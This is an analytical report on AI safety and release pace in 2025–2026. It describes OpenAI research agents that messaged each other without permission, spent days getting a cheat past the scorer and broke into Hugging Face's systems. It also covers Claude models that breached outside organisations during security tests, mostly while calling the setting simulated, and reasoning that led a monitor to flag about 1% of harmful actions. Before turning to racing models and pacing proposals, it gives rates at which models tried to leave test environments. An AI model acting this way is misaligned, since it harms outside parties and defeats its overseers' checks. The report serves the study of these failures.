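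The July repair is the clearest real example so far of treating a symptom without understanding its cause. It was a sensible response to an outage, but the people who made it did not understand what the agents had been doing. A different team at OpenAI had seen some of this behavior six weeks earlier, and that had not been enough to get the failure repaired.

Agents then entered Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were inside part of its internal network. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

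OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They covered many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Testing was also more dangerous than release would have been, because the agents lacked the instructions and filters that surround a model in ChatGPT. The evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up made attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times rarer.

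OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Unauthorised communication and complicated forms of cheating both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the cheating sometimes earned a reward. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse, because agents that could not succeed honestly had an incentive to keep looking for another way. The evaluation had 898 problems, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

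METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, carried out an independent investigation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were using the message board. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation, then spent days trying to make sure that the scorer would accept it. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so it began eight weeks after the first message. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models. Ideally, investigators would also remove parts of that data and retrain to see whether the behaviour went away, much as engineers used a water tank to find out why the Comet broke up.

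### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing security exercises against fictional targets. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

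The earliest of the three breaches dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. A discovery in August supports that complaint. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed, which included a fourth breach from January. It then searched 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

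| What happened | When it began | When the developer recognised it | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Within the following week; full account on 2 May |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breached outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Three other Claude models breached outside systems | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July 2026 | Those affected from 27 July; the public on 30 July |
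| OpenAI's agents communicated without permission | 12 May 2026 | Late May (one team); significance understood in July | The public on 21 July; full account on 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | 10–11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

The companies usually told people within days of understanding what had happened. Nearly all of the delay came before that, ranging from two days for a fault that the public could see to about seven months for one in a stored file. Evidence of the January breach existed as soon as it happened, but nobody had read it because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such tests, and only after they had run.

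Finding the cause took longer still. In July, Anthropic judged the breaches to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgment in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Staff had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its breach and edited the evidence it saw. When the setting looked more real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence that the setting was real was unambiguous.

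The first diagnosis suggested a simple fix, sealing the test environments properly. That would have prevented these four breaches, but not another that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. In that test, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's alignment audits before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company has since added simulations of the incidents to its tests. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in a security exercise, and how often it tried to leave its test environment during other kinds of work.

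| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the large improvement in both columns since Mythos 5. Over the whole series, though, only the figures in the second column generally decline, and they do so unevenly. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the order of the models, because another AI improvises each scenario and tries to bring out bad behaviour. But nobody who had tested only the models before Mythos 5 would have predicted its 82%, so good results on one model were a poor guide to the next.

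### Mistaking the world for a test

Anthropic's figures show that models can behave worse when they treat a setting as fake, whereas people usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the computer systems and the people were real. In 76% of the harmful runs it treated the whole setting as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but said the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only when they said that the setting was fake.

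A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real can still do real harm, because it may be mistaken. The models in the simulations were right that nothing was real, but Mythos 5 wrote the same thing during its real breach, while people's computers were installing its malicious software. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

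These tests are hard to interpret because the model may notice that another AI is playing the people it deals with. Noticing this could lead it to do harm it would not do to real people, or to behave better than it otherwise would. More realistic tests would help, but developers are limited in what they can safely let the model access.

Reading the chain of thought would have exposed the agents at OpenAI in time, but a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 breach, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as a permitted simulation. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

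Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. As the technology news site The Stack noted, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, in a document published with the model in September 2026. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also breaks fewer rules than its predecessor, which gives developers more reason to trust it even though they are less able to check whether they should.

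### When release comes too late

Developers handle a fault well when they can describe it in advance, trigger it within minutes and score it automatically, as they can with most of the ten failures that Claude's agents worked on. Public release also helps them catch faults that nobody thought to measure, provided that ordinary people encounter these faults often, can tell that something is wrong, and suffer little lasting harm before developers fix them. GPT-4o's flattery met all three of these conditions.

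The incidents of 2026 met almost none of them. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to have public users. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in its pre-release evaluations. Faults like these develop during training and can do harm during testing, so a developer that waits to learn about them from public use learns too late. Releasing models more gradually would not have revealed these faults any sooner.

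Developers can look for problems earlier. Anthropic's staff caught Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer soon after they appeared, and undoing the damage set training back three days. OpenAI did not recognise what its agents had been doing until 69 days after the first message, and by then the repair involved another company's servers.

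## How large are the steps that developers take, and how long do they test?

OpenAI says it approaches safety by taking incremental steps while continuously measuring and testing. If this is accurate, each model should differ only modestly from the last, and the company should have time to learn from one before it releases the next. If developers instead release the most powerful system they can build as soon as they can, "iterative" means little more than that one model follows another. Release dates, test scores and testers' accounts give some idea of which description fits better.

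### One model in four sizes

The clearest example of an incremental release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but feared misuse, so at first it released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (essentially the model's weights). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1,558-million version in November. Each new version was two to three times as large as the last, and people had about three months to get used to each one before the next came out.

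OpenAI made good use of the intervals by publishing samples of the larger versions' writing, so that researchers could practise detecting it, and by arranging for four research institutions to study the full model before release. In August 2019, OpenAI reported a survey by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

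Detection was less encouraging. Existing methods were right 90 to 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to reach at least 99.9%. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time wrongly flags about five human-written articles for every machine-written one it catches.

By November the Cornell group had compared three of the sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

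OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 resembled Fermi's procedure fairly well, since OpenAI gathered evidence at each size and let it influence the last step. But the stages only controlled who could use the model. OpenAI had built the largest version before it released the smallest, so nothing it learned that year could have affected the size of the model it trained. It also set no test in advance. In August it planned to release the full version within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change this plan, but it didn't say how bad they would have to be.

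Waiting also became less effective at limiting access. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the sequence anyway, to give the field an example of a full staged release.

### An argument about history

OpenAI later attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI's posts from 2019 support him. In them, the company justified the staged release by the risk of misuse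 and predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time, as someone who expected gradual progress would.

Brundage was more worried about what the new account implied for later models. He thought it put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, the company should "just keep shipping". OpenAI never stated such a rule, and it accepts in the same document that some future models may be too risky for general release. But the burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is soon after a model finishes training. After an ambiguous test result, a developer that has to show its model is safe will run more tests, while one that needs proof of danger will release the model. Less than two months after Brundage's complaint, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though some of its testers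 felt something was off.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, came closest to saying that "iterative" is the wrong word. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI could do this, because some of its systems might differ significantly from earlier ones. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the policy an excuse to release products without properly testing them, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called it "reckless experimenting on the public". Trager's objection is easier to check than theirs because it is about the size of the changes.

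### Measuring the steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available measure of how much each model improves on earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

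Seventeen models set new records after GPT-4 and up to June 2026, according to a table by Epoch AI. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the latest record holder, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5, an average gain of 2.1 points per record. The two largest gains were 6.6 points, by OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and 6.0 points, by o1 three months later. No other gain exceeded 3.2 points. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median time at the top has since been about seven weeks.

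These figures reflect fairly well on the developers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are nearly 24 points apart on Epoch's scale, and the industry covered that distance in ten steps. Many of the steps are also smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and another edition of Epoch's index puts Fable 5 slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

However, this average compares each model with the best from any company, and a developer learns mainly from its own models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by 2.0 points because OpenAI was already well ahead, but it scored 8.4 points higher than any earlier Google model. The table shows some of the larger steps in Epoch's data, measured both ways.

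| New model | Developer's previous best | Days between releases | Gain on the record | Gain on the developer's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI, September 2024) | GPT-4o | 37 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 166 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 367 | None | 19.5 |
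| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Many steps are much smaller. Anthropic gained 1.0 point from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and 1.8 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 row makes Anthropic's step look more abrupt than it was, because the company had been learning from another powerful model, Mythos Preview, since at least April. Still, the larger figure seems closer to what users noticed. *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Fable 5 a step change.

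Trager's doubt seems most justified for o1-mini and o1. They were among the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and Epoch finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. OpenAI warns that lessons from one training method may not hold for a new one. It therefore had the most reason to distrust its earlier lessons when it took its largest recorded steps.

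### Small gains that look like leaps

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's later pages, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, report 30% for Opus 5 in July and 63% for Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, but Astra used extra software features for managing its context, and the foundation treats 63% as the fair comparison.

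Steady progress can produce jumps like these. Suppose that each additional point on an index doubles a model's odds of solving a problem. A model that starts with a 1.5% success rate and improves by two points with each release would go to 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and then 94%. All five steps are equal on the index, but the success rate would rise by less than 5 percentage points in the first release and by 30 in the third.

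The same could be true of a dangerous ability. After a step no larger than the average record, a model that breaks into a well-defended system one time in five would succeed half the time. The apparent size of a step also depends on the test. OpenAI reports that Astra, tested without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the scores were 42.4% and 30.3%.

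Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a step. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) says Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that this minor update raised the model's score for software engineering from 56% to 70%, and for interpreting charts from 45% to 73%.

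OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports smaller gains over GPT-6 Astra, of 5 to 9 percentage points on several benchmarks. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that is rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response.

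An average of 2.1 points is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Reactor crews count layers of fuel because each layer brings the pile closer to criticality by a fairly predictable amount. Nobody knows how much closer two points on Epoch's index bring a model to doing something catastrophic, and the amount probably differs between abilities.

### The largest model they can build?

Developers don't always train the largest model they can. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch's researchers explained in 2025 that OpenAI could then get more improvement from additional RL on a smaller model than from another enormous pretraining run. They estimate that GPT-5's training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, nearly eight times as many.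 Epoch labels both figures speculative.

GPT-5 was nevertheless the most capable of the three, scoring 150.0 on Epoch's index, compared with 146.9 for Grok 4 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5. A regulator that judged steps by computing power alone would have seen the move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as a step backwards, although GPT-5 scored more than 12 points higher.

A more careful version of the charge is that developers release the most capable model they have, whatever its size. This is often nearly true, but OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear exception. Anthropic also limits direct access to Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted. Mythos 5.2 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions. According to Webtekno, Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without vetting, but only through a tool that scans their code for flaws.

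### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious now, "not less".

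The testers also complained about the versions they were given. Some had received checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former employee called this bad practice, though OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI had also promised to retrain some models for dangerous tasks, to find out what they could do for someone determined to misuse them. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models.

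OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No agreed standard required the retraining tests. OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Automation does make calendar time a weaker basis for comparing tests. Suppose that testers would take 60 days on average to find a particular fault, and are equally likely to find it on any day. A six-month test would catch it 95% of the time, and a one-week test only 11%. If automation fit ten days' worth of testing into each day, the one-week test would catch it 69% of the time, but would still miss nearly a third of such faults before release.

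Sixty days of testing may be realistic. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a brief summary of the Financial Times report, mentions that testers took two months to uncover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. Automation helps much less with faults that nobody has written a test for, such as the flattery of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released later that month.

Outside testers still had trouble in 2026. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other external testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, whereas the kettle engineer reran the whole test after widening the channel.

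Long testing doesn't guarantee that a model is safe either. Anthropic said that its own staff, private testers and two governments had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. Soon after release, the National Security Agency reportedly judged that people could remove some of the model's protections. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. A large total of hours can also come from a short test, because fifty people working full time put in 2,000 hours in a week.

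Developers sometimes give themselves more time to test by widening access in stages. OpenAI's 2025 post left out staged release, as Nolan noted, but the company has used it since. In late June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to Latent.Space's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna* (2026), and Epoch dates the general release to 9 July. The staged release took about two weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

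Anthropic allowed more time for Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws by itself. It gave partner organisations early access so they could look for flaws and fix them. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but the timing suggests that staged access helped people prepare.

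### New models before old lessons

Frequent releases do keep each change small, which is the main reply to Trager, but they also leave less time to learn from each model. Developers have taken from two days to about seven months to recognise serious failures. Between the January 2026 breach by an early version of Opus 4.6 and the discovery of that breach in August, Anthropic released seven of the models in Epoch's table, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available eight weeks after its research agents began sending one another unauthorised messages, and the day before those agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

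How far the frontier moves before a failure comes to light depends on the rate of progress and the delay, and not on how many releases divide up the distance:

distance = rate of progress × delay in recognising the failure

At 14 points a year, the frontier advances less than a tenth of a point in two days, which is why OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o. It advances 2.6 points in the 69 days that OpenAI took to recognise what its agents were doing, and about 8 points in seven months, as much as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Developers who learn something that late are learning about a much weaker system than the current frontier, even if every release in between was a small step.

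Developers could shorten that distance by going more slowly or by finding failures sooner. A developer that took steps of two points and waited seven months after each would advance by 3.4 points a year, about a quarter of the current rate. If it could find and repair serious failures within seven weeks, it could advance by nearly 15 points a year, slightly faster than the frontier does now, and still apply what it learned from each step before taking the next. Frequent releases help only if they reveal failures sooner. They did for GPT-4o, but not for the breaches, which happened in tests that the public never saw.

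On this evidence, the pace is a clearer problem than the size of the steps. Developers have repeatedly released new models before they understood what earlier ones had done. Most steps are small by the only general measure available, though it is a weak indicator of danger, and larger steps tend to come when a developer changes its methods or catches up with a rival.

It is harder to judge whether releases depend on test results, because sometimes they do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, and in 2019 it let readers' ratings influence the last stage of GPT-2's release. In both cases, OpenAI decided what the results meant after seeing them. By contrast, EDF knew before starting the Flamanville reactor that it would need its regulator's approval to go above 25% power.

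## Why does competition make small steps hard to keep?

A developer that stops to understand one model before building the next gives its rivals time to get ahead. Companies that would all prefer a slower pace can therefore end up going fast, even if none of them is reckless.

### Two developers and one test

Suppose two AI companies have similar models ready and are competing for $10 billion of business. Each can spend three months on a safety test before release, or skip it. If both test or both skip, they release at the same time and get $5 billion each. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and takes $8 billion, which leaves $2 billion for the other.

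An untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident. An accident would cost each company $20 billion, whichever one caused it, because customers and lawmakers would turn against the whole industry. So each untested model costs each company $2 billion on average. The table shows how much each company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, with the first company's figure first.

| | Second company tests | Second company skips |
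|---|---|---|
| First company tests | 5 and 5 | 0 and 6 |
| First company skips | 6 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the second company tests, the first earns $6 billion by skipping and $5 billion by testing. If the second company skips, the first earns $1 billion by skipping and nothing by testing. Skipping pays better either way, and the second company is in the same position. So both skip and earn $1 billion each, when they could have earned $5 billion each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test doesn't solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise.

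Skipping the test gains a company $3 billion in sales and costs it $2 billion in expected accident losses. It also costs the rival $2 billion, but the company has no financial reason to count that. Both companies would do better to test if the extra sales were worth less than $2 billion, or if each company's own expected losses from skipping were more than $3 billion.

The companies will also face the same choice with their next models. A company that skips testing gains an extra $1 billion once, but if its rival then skips every time too, it loses $4 billion on each later model. Two companies could keep each other careful this way for years if each can see whether the other really tested and both expect to face the choice again. They won't face it again if the first company to build a powerful enough system wins for good.

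### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race of that kind, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

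A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The team has no reason to cut further when the gain equals the cost:

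ε × se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

With n teams and enmity e, the teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as giving up every precaution. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

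| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has to choose its precautions as though it were average, but a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

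There are exceptions. When capability differences and enmity are both small, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra competitors can also reduce the danger. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

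These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real chance of a disaster. The model also leaves out most of what makes iteration work, since it includes only one race and teams can't learn from taking precautions or from small accidents. The model is most relevant to developers who believe they are approaching a first critical try.

AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since they can read one another's benchmark scores within days of a release. That doesn't mean they should keep everything secret. The teams in the model learn about capability, whereas the two companies in the earlier example needed to know about each other's tests. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

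In a newer model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible outcomes: both sides pause; both race; both want to pause but fear that the other won't; or the leader pauses while the side behind rushes to catch up. The last situation ends if the side behind comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe, but not if it merely has fewer chips. If so, a developer may slow its rivals more by showing them what went wrong in its own tests than by trying to stay far ahead.

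### Exceptions for rivals

Two of the leading developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards that the company requires for models capable of contributing to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A section on "marginal risk" considers what happens if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements for that type of capability, but only if:

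- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's reason is that the rival's system would raise overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This makes sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it, so strict safeguards on one model achieve less if another has none. It makes much less sense for a misaligned model that does harm by itself. If two companies each have a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%, nearly double the risk from one model.

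The first condition should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in that situation, but OpenAI decides whether the condition has been met. The third keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it also means that how careful OpenAI has to be depends partly on the least careful developer.

Anthropic made a larger change. In 2023 it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the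 world could end up less safe. It kept other commitments, including those to publish safety goals and report regularly on risk.

The argument is reasonable for a company that is more careful than its rivals, provided that its pause wouldn't persuade any of them to slow down. But every company can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses. A pause that depends on having a lead also resembles the leader's strategy in the racing model, which is to take fewer precautions as the second team gets closer. Two developers that were level would have no lead to use for a pause, however worrying their test results were.

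### Asking someone else to apply the brake

Many people inside these companies agree that competition is the obstacle. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives the total as 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

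The letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

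People who work for AI companies have a motive to say that no company can slow down alone, because it excuses their employers for not slowing down. But they also know the pressure firsthand, and they were asking for a mechanism that could restrict their own work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that he thought a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel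 under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects, fairly, that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models a gold mine of insight and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument for iteration, since it assumes people can learn a lot from today's systems if they have the time.

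His plan has three steps, ordered by how many other people have to agree. The first, which Anthropic has committed to, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for governments to coordinate globally. The second step is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial.

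Altman replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. The next day he added that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model.

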